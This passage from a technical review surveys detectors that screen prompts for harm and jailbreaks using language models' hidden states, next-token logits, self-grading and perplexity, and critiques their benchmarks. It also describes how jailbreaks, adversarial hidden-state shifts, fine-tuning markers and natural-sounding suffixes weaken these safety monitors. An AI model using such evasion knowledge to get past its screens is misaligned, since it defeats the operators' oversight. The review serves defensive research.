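*Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) presented Layer Enhanced Classification (LEC), an early method that adds only a small classifier to a language model. LEC removes the upper layers of a small model and trains a linear classifier on the hidden state from the highest remaining layer. One version kept 12 of the 24 layers of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose hidden states have 896 numbers, so the classifier had only 897 trained parameters (896 weights and a bias). The paper describes the classifier as penalised logistic regression, but the software it names fits a penalised least-squares regression to the labels.

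A pruned model of this kind runs separately from the chat model, like the text encoder in an embedding detector. Sawtell and colleagues also proposed attaching the classifier to a chat model while it answers users, which would make it a probe of that model's own hidden states.

The LEC experiments used 2,500 unsafe prompts from the SALAD collection and 2,500 safe opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots. On about 1,700 held-out prompts, LEC reached an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.71 and 0.65 for the 8-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. LEC needed only 15 training examples to outperform GPT-4o.

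This comparison favours LEC. The safe and unsafe prompts came from different collections, so the classifier could learn to recognise a prompt's source, as with Reflex-Guard. The other models weren't trained on these collections and had to apply their own definitions of harm.

Sawtell and colleagues got a best F1 of 0.95 from the Qwen model whether they kept 5, 12 or all 24 layers. They concluded that middle layers work best, but in Qwen the middle layer's advantage was that it needed fewer training examples. It passed GPT-4o after 15, compared with 35 for the full model. On a second task, detecting prompt injections, the first layer alone gave an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for twelve layers. A model's first layer does little to interpret a sentence, so much of that test probably depends on surface wording.

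Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, instead used a much larger classifier on the final layer. They fed the last token's hidden state from Llama-3.1-8B to a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters, which they trained and tested separately on three data sets.

| Data set | What the labels describe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plainly worded part | Prompts | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
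| BeaverTails | Answers | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | Prompts | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

WildJailbreak contains both plain and disguised requests, but Khatri and colleagues used only the roughly 100,000 plain ones, so the first result doesn't cover jailbreaks. The plain requests are also synthetic, and the test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts.

The network's lower score on BeaverTails is weak evidence about how well it screens prompts. Annotators labelled the BeaverTails question-and-answer pairs by whether the answer was harmful, while the paper describes a network that processes prompts. If a question has one safe answer and one harmful answer, a classifier that sees only the question can't classify both pairs correctly. The guard models' scores, including 84.4 for WildGuard and 89.9 for BeaverDam, come from an earlier paper that evaluated the harmfulness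 of answers.

AEGIS 2.0 does have prompt labels, and on it the network scored 83.5, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. But the network had trained on AEGIS 2.0 data, and the guards' scores again came from an earlier paper. LEG, the fine-tuned encoder with 304 million parameters, scored 87.5 after training on the same data set. Small differences in data preparation may explain part of LEG's lead over the network, but using the chat model's hidden states doesn't guarantee a better screen than a separate encoder.

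Khatri and colleagues also conclude that safety information in hidden states is "linearly separable". Their experiment can't show this, because they used a non-linear network and did not compare it with a linear probe.

### Combining several layers

The best layer varies between models and between kinds of harm, so several detectors use more than one. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, ToxicDetector. It uses GPT-4o to turn sample toxic prompts into short descriptions of general concepts, such as committing crimes. At every layer, it compares the new prompt's last-token hidden state with those of the concepts and keeps the highest similarity. A small neural network then classifies the prompt using these similarities, one per layer. ToxicDetector was 96.4% accurate on the RealToxicityPrompts data set, with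 a false positive rate of 2.0%.

The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, compares each prompt with two averages, or prototypes, at each layer. One is the average hidden state of the safe training prompts, and the other is that of the harmful ones. It measures the distance from the prompt's hidden state *h* to a prototype *μ* with a formula called the Mahalanobis distance:

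*d*(*h*, *μ*) = √((*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*))

As in LDA, the matrix Σ describes how hidden states vary among prompts with the same label. For example, suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and that among such prompts the first has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25. The safe prototype is (0, 0), the harmful one is (2, 2), and a new prompt is at (2, 0.5).

| Distance measure | To the safe prototype | To the harmful prototype | Nearer prototype |
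|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 2.06 | 1.50 | Harmful |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.41 | 3.00 | Safe |

The prompt matches the harmful prototype only on the first number, which says little about its label. The Mahalanobis distance discounts that match.

MLPM converts the two distances into a probability of harm at each layer, then takes a weighted sum of these probabilities across layers. (The printed formula for converting distances gives the more distant class the higher probability, so it is evidently missing a minus sign.) A penalty during training sets many of the weights to zero, so the detector uses only some layers. The most useful layers were in the middle of Mistral and at the end of OLMo2.

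Both prototypes share Σ, so the difference between their squared distances from *h* is a linear function of *h*, with weights proportional to those of LDA. MLPM is therefore essentially a weighted vote among linear probes on different layers.

HERALD, the detector of Mohammad and Bayazıt, also uses LDA at every layer, but classifies the way the scores change from layer to layer. At each layer it calculates the cosine between the last token's hidden state and the LDA direction, which gives a number from −1 to 1. Harmful prompts tend to start near zero and rise steadily, while harmless ones stay flat or go up and down. HERALD summarises this sequence in seven numbers and passes them to a tiny neural network. Here are two invented prompts in a five-layer model, with 0.3 as the threshold for a high score:

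| | Steady rise | Erratic path |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by layer | 0.02, 0.10, 0.22, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.05, −0.10, 0.12, −0.05, 0.45 |
| Final score | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mean score | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Total rise | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Share of steps that go up | 100% | 50% |
| Average bend in the path | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| First layer above the threshold | 4 | 5 |
| Score at that layer | 0.35 | 0.45 |

HERALD can separate these prompts, which a probe on the final layer would treat alike. The extra information helped modestly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 was 84.7 with the final score alone and 86.3 with all seven numbers. With OLMo2, the gain on WildJailbreak was larger, from 96.3 to 98.4.

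Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute that gain to jailbreaks revealing their aim gradually through the text. This doesn't explain a rise across layers, though, because HERALD follows only the last token, and every layer computes that token's hidden state with access to the whole prompt.

Both teams trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of plain and disguised prompts, and tested on the same eight data sets. Neither compared its detector with the other's.

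| Chat model | MLPM, average F1 | HERALD, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3 | 86.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Best guard model in the same paper | 88.9 | 87.8 |

MLPM scores higher than HERALD with every chat model, although the teams may have calculated F1 differently. Each detector beats the best guard in its paper only when it runs on OLMo2. That guard is WildGuard in the MLPM paper, while Mohammad and Bayazıt identify the one they compare with HERALD only as "Guard D". Even on OLMo2, HERALD trailed the best guard by 4.3 points on ToxicChat and 8.4 on OpenAI's moderation set, although both gaps are given as 2 to 4 points in the HERALD paper's text.

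These averages make all the detectors look better than they are. Two of the eight sets contain no harmless prompts, and WildJailbreak's test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. Based on the counts Chrabąszcz and colleagues give, a screen that flagged every prompt would have an average F1 of 70.8. It would score 95.0 on WildJailbreak, slightly more than MLPM's 94.7 with Llama.

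Mohammad and Bayazıt say they averaged F1 over the harmful and harmless classes, which should penalise indiscriminate flagging. But HERALD still averaged 77.2 on Llama with random directions in place of the LDA ones. It averaged 80.6 when it used the first token, whose hidden state can't reflect any later word. A lead of one or two points means little when these controls score so high.

MLPM's results on harmless prompts are more informative. With Llama, it flagged an average of 0.8% of prompts across seven ordinary data sets. It flagged nothing on several of these, including school mathematics, but flagged 3.9% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca. The Alpaca rate is probably closer to what an operator of a general chatbot would see.

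Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested which parts of the design matter. On Llama's last layer, replacing ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance raised average F1 from 77.2 to 86.3, and adding more layers raised it to 88.3. The chat model's own training mattered just as much, as F1 was only 78.3 with the version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. MLPM reached an F1 of 86.2 with only 1,000 training prompts. On WildGuardMix, it misclassified 23.7% of the examples about social stereotypes and discrimination but none of those about violence or cyberattacks.

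### Harmful requests and harmful answers

All these probes learn to recognise harmful requests, but a chat model may refuse such requests on its own. In a test by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, Llama gave harmful answers to 36.2% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. Refusing every prompt that MLPM flagged reduced this to 15.5% but raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 2.5% to 5.9%. Llama would have responded safely to many of the flagged harmful prompts anyway.

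Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Safety Probes* that a probe's success at detecting harmful input does not show that it can predict the model's behaviour. They tested probes on versions of Llama, Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 12 billion parameters, in five scenarios: requests framed as tests, jailbreaks, persona changes, pressure to agree with the user, and mixed languages.

The first scenario gives the clearest comparison. It placed 1,000 requests per model inside text resembling either a benchmark or a casual conversation. Li and colleagues used AUROC to compare the probe with a combination of three guard models. When predicting unsafe answers, the guards could see the answer, but the probe had only the hidden states from the prompt.

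| What the score should predict | Probe | Three guard models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the request is harmful | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Whether the answer is unsafe | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The probe's lead on harmful requests disappears when the task is to predict unsafe answers. Its lead also depends on what it is compared with. It shrinks from 0.08 to 0.018 against the single best guard, which Li and colleagues picked after seeing the results. In predicting behaviour, the probe appeared to lead a simple list of 16 refusal phrases by about 0.4.

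In a follow-up study, Li and colleagues trained new linear probes on whether the model's answer was safe. These probes can score a prompt very differently from probes for harmful requests. For example, when a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and Llama refused, a probe for harmful requests correctly gave the prompt 0.998, and the probe for unsafe answers correctly gave it 0.069.

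The new probes predicted unsafe answers well, with an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 on the other models. Among harmful requests alone, they separated safe from unsafe answers with an AUROC between 0.810 and 0.973, so they weren't merely detecting harmful requests. The hidden states at the end of a prompt therefore contain information about what the model will do, but a probe has to be trained on labelled answers to use it.

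The two probes would lead an operator to block very different numbers of prompts. Half of the 1,000 requests were harmful, but only 49 of Llama's answers counted as unsafe, so a perfect detector of harmful requests would block at least 451 requests that Llama handled safely. That may suit an operator who wants to log or discourage every harmful request. Intervening only when the model is about to give an unsafe answer would require the second kind of probe.

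These results are also less certain because the models gave few unsafe answers, between 42 and 52 each for three of the four. Four other language models labeled the answers, and an answer counted as unsafe only if at least three of them agreed. Errors that the labeling models share would go unnoticed. Li and colleagues planned to report agreement with human annotators but could not recover the completed labels.

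In the original comparison, the text around each request also contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. The follow-up removed the numbering clue and kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split, but it covered only the first scenario. The other four scenarios provide little evidence about behaviour. In the jailbreak scenario, all the answers had the same label. In the persona scenario, answer length alone predicted the outcome for Llama almost perfectly. In the agreement scenario, the models that assigned the labels often disagreed with one another.

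A probe may not inherit all of the chat model's abilities. In the language scenario, on requests that mixed English with another language, probes for harmful requests had an average AUROC of 0.503, no better than chance, measured against labels from Llama Guard 3. Training the probes on ten languages instead of English alone did not raise the average, which was 0.497.

Li and colleagues also shifted the hidden states slightly in the direction that would most mislead the original probes, without changing the answers. AUROC fell to almost zero for all ten probes tested, meaning that nearly every harmful prompt now scored below nearly every harmless one. This attack requires direct access to the model's internals, which an ordinary user doesn't have. The study did not test whether rewording a prompt could have the same effect.

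## Detectors that read the model's next-token scores

A chat model may answer a harmful request and still give a refusal word such as "Sorry" a much higher score than it usually does for harmless prompts. This can happen because a jailbreak only has to push that score below the score of a word like "Sure". Hu and colleagues designed their logit detector, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), to detect this difference. They started with two simpler detectors.

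### From counting refusals to reading scores

One way to measure how close a model comes to refusing a prompt is to sample many answers to it. Hu and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 for each of 200 ToxicChat prompts, half of them toxic, and counted the answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase. A threshold on this count classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. But Llama 2 apparently refused some harmless prompts all 100 times, and no threshold can separate those from toxic prompts with the same count. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught none of the toxic prompts. It also requires far too much computation, because the model must generate 100 answers to screen one prompt.

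The logits for the first token of the answer give a similar signal in one forward pass. When Hu and colleagues split the prompts at the median of each score, the refusal count and the logit for "Sorry" agreed on 86% of them. Logits also avoid tied counts, so they work better when false alarms must be rare.

| Score | Accuracy | True positives at 10% false positives | True positives at 1% false positives |
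|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals among 100 answers | 80.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Logit for "Sorry" | 81.0% | 30% | 9% |
| Logit for "Cannot" | 75.5% | 45% | 13% |
| Logit for "I" | 78.5% | 47% | 31% |

The token "I" did best at low false positive rates, probably because Llama 2 rarely starts an answer with it except in refusals such as "I cannot". The last column is only a rough guide, because a 1% false positive rate on 100 harmless prompts is one false alarm.

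### A classifier over the whole vocabulary

MULI uses the first-token scores of every token in the vocabulary, so nobody has to choose the refusal words. It converts the probability *p*ᵢ of each token into log-odds, then rescales them using the mean and standard deviation of that token's log-odds in the training prompts:

*z*ᵢ = ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)), and *x*ᵢ = (*z*ᵢ − mean of *z*ᵢ) / (standard deviation of *z*ᵢ)

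A logistic regression with one weight *w*ᵢ per token and a constant *b* combines the results into one score. Training minimises the same loss as for a linear probe, plus a penalty of 0.001 × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|). The penalty pushes the weights of uninformative tokens towards zero, which makes this a sparse logistic regression.

Log-odds work better than plain probabilities because refusal words have tiny probabilities whenever the model is about to comply. Suppose "Cannot" has a probability of one in a million after a harmless prompt and one in ten thousand after a jailbreak. The model will almost certainly comply with both, and the probabilities differ by only 0.0001, but the log-odds differ by 4.6, which a classifier can easily use. When Hu and colleagues gave MULI plain probabilities instead, its AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.913 to 0.365. Removing the penalty lowered it only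 to 0.891.

The trained weights only partly match the original idea. After training on ToxicChat, "Unable" and "Cannot" had some of the largest weights towards toxicity, but "Sorry" had little or none. After training on LMSYS-Chat-1M, "Sorry" ranked in the top 3%. Scores for different refusal words probably rise together, so the classifier can use one in place of another.

MULI is also closely related to a linear probe. The model computes its logits by multiplying the final hidden state *h*, after a last rescaling, by a fixed matrix *U*. A weighted sum of the raw logits is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*:

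*w* · (*Uh*) + *b* = (*U*ᵀ*w*) · *h* + *b*

Hu and colleagues tested a version of MULI that used raw logits, which amounts to a linear probe on the last layer. It caught 45.0% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 42.5% for the standard version. The model computes its tens of thousands of logits from one hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the logits can't contain information about the prompt that this hidden state lacks.

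### How well MULI worked

Hu and colleagues trained and tested MULI on ToxicChat, and separately on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M that they labelled themselves. They compared it with Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service, and the logit for "Cannot" alone.

| Detector | ToxicChat AUPRC | ToxicChat, true positives at 1% false positives | ToxicChat, at 0.1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
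| MULI on Llama-2-7B | 0.913 | 81.2% | 42.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama Guard | 0.701 | 49.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.631 | 39.0% | 6.1% | 63.7% |
| Logit for "Cannot" | 0.540 | 34.0% | 8.3% | 2.0% |

MULI also did better than GPT-4o when Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each prompt was toxic. On ToxicChat, MULI caught 86.7% of toxic prompts and GPT-4o caught 71.8%, both at a false positive rate of 1.4%.

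These comparisons favour MULI because it was the only detector trained on prompts and labels from the same collection as the test set. Results across data sets are a fairer guide. A MULI trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M caught 33.4% of toxic prompts in ToxicChat at a 0.1% false positive rate, still several times Llama Guard's figure. The loss was larger in the other direction, with detection on LMSYS-Chat-1M falling from 66.9% to 31.3% when MULI had trained on ToxicChat. That was about half of what OpenAI's service caught. AUPRC barely reflected this loss, falling only from 0.982 to 0.959.

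Neither version of MULI was trained on OpenAI's moderation set. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the two versions caught 24.9% and 25.9% of its harmful prompts, compared with about 15% for both Llama Guard and OpenAI's service. The four detectors' AUPRCs were within 0.03 of one another. MULI's advantage on unfamiliar prompts therefore seems to be mostly among the highest-scoring prompts, the only ones a strict threshold flags.

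MULI needs very little training data to be useful. Trained on nine harmless prompts and one toxic one, it reached an AUPRC of 0.769 on ToxicChat and caught 13.8% of toxic prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate, more than either Llama Guard or OpenAI's service. That result must depend heavily on which toxic prompt the developer picks. With 50 to 2,000 training prompts, the detection rate stayed between 28% and 33%, and it passed 40% only with 4,000.

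The errors are mostly borderline cases. Among the harmless ToxicChat prompts, "Tell me something risque" had one of the three highest scores. Among the toxic ones, a request for the best version of "Walter whites recipe" had one of the three lowest. The request never mentions drugs, so a reader has to know that Walter White makes methamphetamine in a television series. Another missed prompt asks whether two long biographies mention the same names, and one biography contains a single obscene sentence. The first word of the model's response depends on the comparison task, so the obscene sentence may barely change a refusal score.

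### Why the scores depend on refusal training

A logit detector works best if training has also linked harmful requests to particular opening words, whereas a hidden-state probe can use anything the model represents about a prompt. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It reports that linear probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the untuned models. In the tuned models, it found that the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time, added much more support for refusal words and did so more selectively for harmful prompts.

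A tuned model can also recognise that a prompt is harmful and still fail to refuse it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a linear probe on layer 16 identified harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet in six combinations of prompt and layer, running or skipping a single later layer turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer. In such cases, the request was recognisable as harmful in the middle of the network, but the final scores, which a logit detector reads, depended on the later layers.

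Hu and colleagues built MULI on 15 models and found that it generally worked better on those that resisted human-written jailbreaks. These are some of their results on ToxicChat:

| Model that supplies the logits | AUPRC | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.917 | 46.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.914 | 43.9% |
| Koala-7B | 0.900 | 37.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.885 | 32.9% |
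| Llama-3-8B | 0.862 | 28.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.863 | 27.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, quantised | 0.784 | 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.635 | 9.4% |

(The figure for Llama-2-7B differs slightly from the 42.5% in the main results.) Refusal training can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2, released in 2019, had none, but MULI still caught more toxic prompts at this threshold with GPT-2's logits than Llama Guard did. The likely first words after a prompt also reflect its topic and style, and MULI can learn from those too. Newer models are not always better, since Llama-3-8B scored well below both versions of Llama 2.

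Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and operators use it widely because the answers usually change little. It cut MULI's detection rate from 43.9% to 18.2%, and from 27.4% to 0.6% at the strictest threshold tested, which allowed no false alarms. Rounding errors may hardly affect the scores of the most likely words, which determine the answer, but disturb the scores of unlikely words, which MULI relies on. A detector that works on the full model therefore needs retesting, and probably retraining, on the quantised one.

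Fine-tuning can move refusal scores even more directly. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B with a special marker token tied to hazardous biology. Adding the marker to a prompt lowered the score for "Sorry" by 5.5 and for "Cannot" by 4.7, measured at a layer near the end of the network. A drop of 5.5 makes a word about 245 times less likely relative to words whose scores stay the same. The score for "Cannot" fell by 4.2 even in a version that used the marker only in fine-tuning. An operator who fine-tunes a chat model can't assume an existing logit detector will still work.

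Logit detectors probably also share a weakness of last-token probes, because the first-token logits depend on the same position in the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined jailbreaks that a probe at this position had missed. For Llama-3.1-8B, software found the original harmful request word for word in 87 of the 250 missed prompts. The probe's score reached 0.998 within the request but was only 0.174 at the last token. At the last token, the probe still caught 98% of a sample of plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench.

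### Confidence in the first word

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), which flags a prompt if the highest first-token probability is below a threshold, regardless of which token it is. A jailbreak request conflicts with the model's refusal training, so the probability may be split between words that begin an answer and words that begin a refusal.

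Plain harmful requests don't usually cause this split. The documentation of *SDialog* (2025), a dialogue toolkit, reports that Llama-3-8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests, since most of its refusals begin that way. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", averaging only 0.26, partly because different questions call for different openings. FJD would therefore tend to pass a request that the model confidently refuses. That is fine for stopping bad answers, but it makes FJD unsuitable for logging harmful requests.

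Chen and colleagues add two steps to widen the gap. First, they put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the user's prompt. This tends to raise the model's confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks, possibly because the jailbreak text draws most of the model's attention away from the instruction.

The second step, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant *τ* before the softmax:

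confidence = largest value of exp(logit *i* / *τ*) / sum of exp(logit *j* / *τ*) over all tokens *j*

This can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence, as an example from the paper shows. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens.

| | Logits | Confidence at *τ* = 1 | Confidence at *τ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Prompt B | 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Prompt B has two moderately strong alternatives, and a higher temperature gives them more weight. Chen and colleagues think jailbreaks tend to look like B. They choose the temperature using labelled training prompts, so the method needs some data.

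The tests of each step used jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an attack that repeatedly mutates and recombines readable prompts until one works. The figures are AUROC scores.

| | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.874 | 0.162 | 0.659 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.887 | 0.171 | 0.708 |
| With the instruction | 0.944 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| With both | 0.958 | 0.796 | 0.895 |

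The original idea, that jailbreaks lower the model's confidence, fails on Vicuna. An AUROC of 0.162 means that the model was more confident on the jailbreak than on the harmless prompt in about 84% of comparisons. AutoDAN searches for prompts that make a compliant opening likely, so a successful one can leave the model very confident. The added instruction reverses the ranking and accounts for nearly all of FJD's success on this model. The instruction's exact wording matters less, and even "Let's think step by step" gave an AUROC of 0.961 on Llama-2-7B.

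These results are still weak for a screen that blocks prompts outright. At the thresholds Chen and colleagues report, FJD caught 93.3% of the AutoDAN jailbreaks against Llama-2-7B and flagged 12.9% of harmless prompts. With Vicuna-7B, it caught 67.7% and flagged 22.6%. Another version replaces the written instruction with a trained sequence of token embeddings. It raised the Vicuna AUROC from 0.796 to 0.997 on AutoDAN, an attack used in its training, and from 0.863 to 0.931 on Cipher, an unfamiliar attack that hides requests in code.

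FJD also changes the chat model's answers, because the instruction becomes part of the prompt. The model's win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval rose from 9.4% to 19.6%, and its score on a second benchmark fell from 0.5 to 0.4, though Chen and colleagues call the effect small. An operator would have to test the instruction like any other change to the service.

FJD has the advantage of needing only the top token's probability, which some commercial services reveal. Chen and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5 this way and got AUROCs between 0.943 and 0.955 on jailbreaks built against other models. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses logits from one forward pass to predict whether the answer will be harmful, and reports that the method stays effective on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without access to all the logits.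 MULI as published needs the score of every token, which usually only the company running the model has.

### Asking the model for a grade

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, have a model grade the prompt instead of relying on refusal words. They place the user's text inside an instruction that lists ten kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and have the model rate how malicious the text is from 0 to 9. The grader can be the chat model itself or a separate model.

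The instruction ends with "Score:", so the next token should be a digit. The software converts the logits of the ten digits into probabilities that add up to 1 and keeps the top fifth, which is the two most likely digits. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and calculates the weighted average of the two digits. Suppose "7" has a probability of 0.72 and "8" has 0.18. These become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, so the malice grade is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2. The average takes into account the probability of "8", which would be lost if the model simply wrote "7".

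Reading a verdict from logits only works at the position where the model writes its label. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) points out that the guard model WildGuard writes "Harmful request:" before its label, while Llama Guard 3 writes two line breaks first. At WildGuard's first token, the label words have almost no probability, so a score calculated there would be meaningless.

SelfGrader then asks the opposite question in a second instruction, which has the model grade how benign the prompt is. With equal weight on the two grades, the final score is:

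score = 0.5 × malice + 0.5 × (9 − benignness)

If the same prompt has a benignness grade of 1.5, its score is 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 7.35. The screen flags it because the score is above the threshold of 4.5, the middle of the scale. The benignness grade can also keep the screen from flagging a harmless prompt. A prompt with a malice grade of 5 would be flagged on that grade alone, but a benignness grade of 8 lowers its score to 3.

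Both instructions include example prompts with grades, which Zhang and colleagues call anchors. On the malice scale, a question about baking a chocolate cake gets 0 and one about blackmailing a coworker gets 9. GPT-5 wrote the anchors and checked them for consistency, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand. They also prove that, with enough good anchors, the grade will be close to the correct one under the operator's policy. But their bound on the difference includes the grading model's own error, which they assume and do not measure, so it gives no practical guarantee.

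Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure how much each contributes. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on six kinds of jailbreak and four sets of harmless prompts, using a finer scale of 101 number tokens.

| Version | Average pass rate | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full SelfGrader | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Without anchors | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Malice grade only | 1.2% | 29.3% |
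| Benignness grade only | 75.3% | 0.2% |

The last row of the paper's table gives the pass rate as 48.5%, but that is the sum of the six attack success rates. The pass rates listed for the individual attacks average 75.3%.

Without anchors, the model has little basis for scoring a prompt 3 rather than 7, and most jailbreaks get a low score. With the malice grade alone, the screen flagged 77.4% of the programming tasks in HumanEval, a standard coding test, although none is harmful. Adding the benignness grade reduced that to zero.

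SelfGrader's results depend heavily on how the two grades are weighted. Lowering the malice grade's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the pass rate for human-written jailbreaks from 1.3% to 36.9%. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increased false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, from 6.3% to 13.8%. The pass rate also depends on how many number tokens are kept. It was 1.3% with the top 20 of 101, and between 7.5% and 8.5% with every other number tested. Zhang and colleagues compared these settings on the same prompts used in the main test, so SelfGrader may do somewhat worse on new ones.

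A finer scale catches more jailbreaks, with little gain beyond 101 number tokens. The average pass rate was 11.1% with two number tokens, 6.0% with ten, 2.5% with 101 and 2.2% with 1,000. Not every model can use the finer scales, because each number must be a single token. Vicuna-13B has single tokens only for 0 to 9, and 18.5% of jailbreaks passed when it was the grader. With Qwen2.5-7B as the grader, no jailbreak passed and no harmless prompt was flagged. Replacing Llama-3-8B with either of two specialised safety models (guard models) raised the pass rate from 6.0% to about 18% on the ten-point scale.

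SelfGrader is easier to adapt to a new policy than MULI, which needs labelled prompts and retraining. Zhang and colleagues tested a policy that forbids medical questions by adding a category to the instruction and some medical anchors. SelfGrader then blocked 94.3% of a set of medical exam questions, up from 0.4%, while its false positive rate on ordinary instructions rose only from 1.36% to 1.40%. However, SelfGrader needs two extra forward passes over a long instruction, which MULI avoids.

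### Scores for the words of the prompt

The oldest screens based on token probabilities look at the prompt instead of the answer. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × sum of ln *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens))

If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. The filter targets gibberish suffixes, such as those from GCG, which are hard to predict. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested the filter on whole prompts and on short windows. The windows help when the gibberish is short. If 90 tokens have a probability of 0.1 each and 10 gibberish tokens have 0.0001 each, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20, while that of a window containing only the gibberish is 10,000.

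The perplexity filter flagged about one in ten ordinary AlpacaEval prompts. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), another early study found that perplexity alone could cause many false alarms. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for more natural suffixes. These attacks almost always got past the version that scores the whole prompt at once, but only 20% got past the version that scores it in windows.

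Perplexity is of little use against readable jailbreaks. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a filter strict enough to flag only 0.6% of AlpacaEval prompts let through 93.7% of jailbreaks on average, and 62% of those from GCG. Chen and colleagues found that Cipher prompts had lower perplexity than almost all harmless ones, with AUROCs between 0.007 and 0.027, because they follow a fixed format. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern in Google's re-test on prompt injections, where the filter worked very well on an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly on one that produces readable text. The report also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity.

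A more recent approach follows how the model's uncertainty changes through the prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, apply the matrix that produces the final logits to hidden states in earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. At each token, they calculate the entropy of the resulting next-token probabilities:

entropy = −(sum of *p* ln *p* over all tokens)

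Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. The best score was usually the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. For Llama or Qwen, if the entropy goes 3.0, 2.5, 2.7, 2.0, 1.4, it falls at three of four steps, so the score is 0.75. About two thirds of the way through the network, this score had an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and 0.759 on Gemma-7B. On Gemma, the AUROC dropped to 0.567 at the final layer.

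The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, which consist mainly of plain requests rather than the jailbreaks named in the paper's subtitle, *Detecting Jailbreaks from Entropy Dynamics*. The score also seems to reflect a prompt's form more than its meaning. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with ones from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful requests, AUROC fell to about 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, so the harmless prompts tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

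## Detectors that read gradients

A gradient detector measures how the chat model's parameters would have to change to make a chosen answer more likely. GradSafe, Xie and colleagues' detector, uses the answer "Sure". In some parts of the model, harmful prompts produce similar gradients, while harmless prompts produce gradients that differ from those.

### Why harmful prompts have similar gradients

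The start of the backward pass suggests an explanation. The rate at which the loss for "Sure" changes with each logit is simple:

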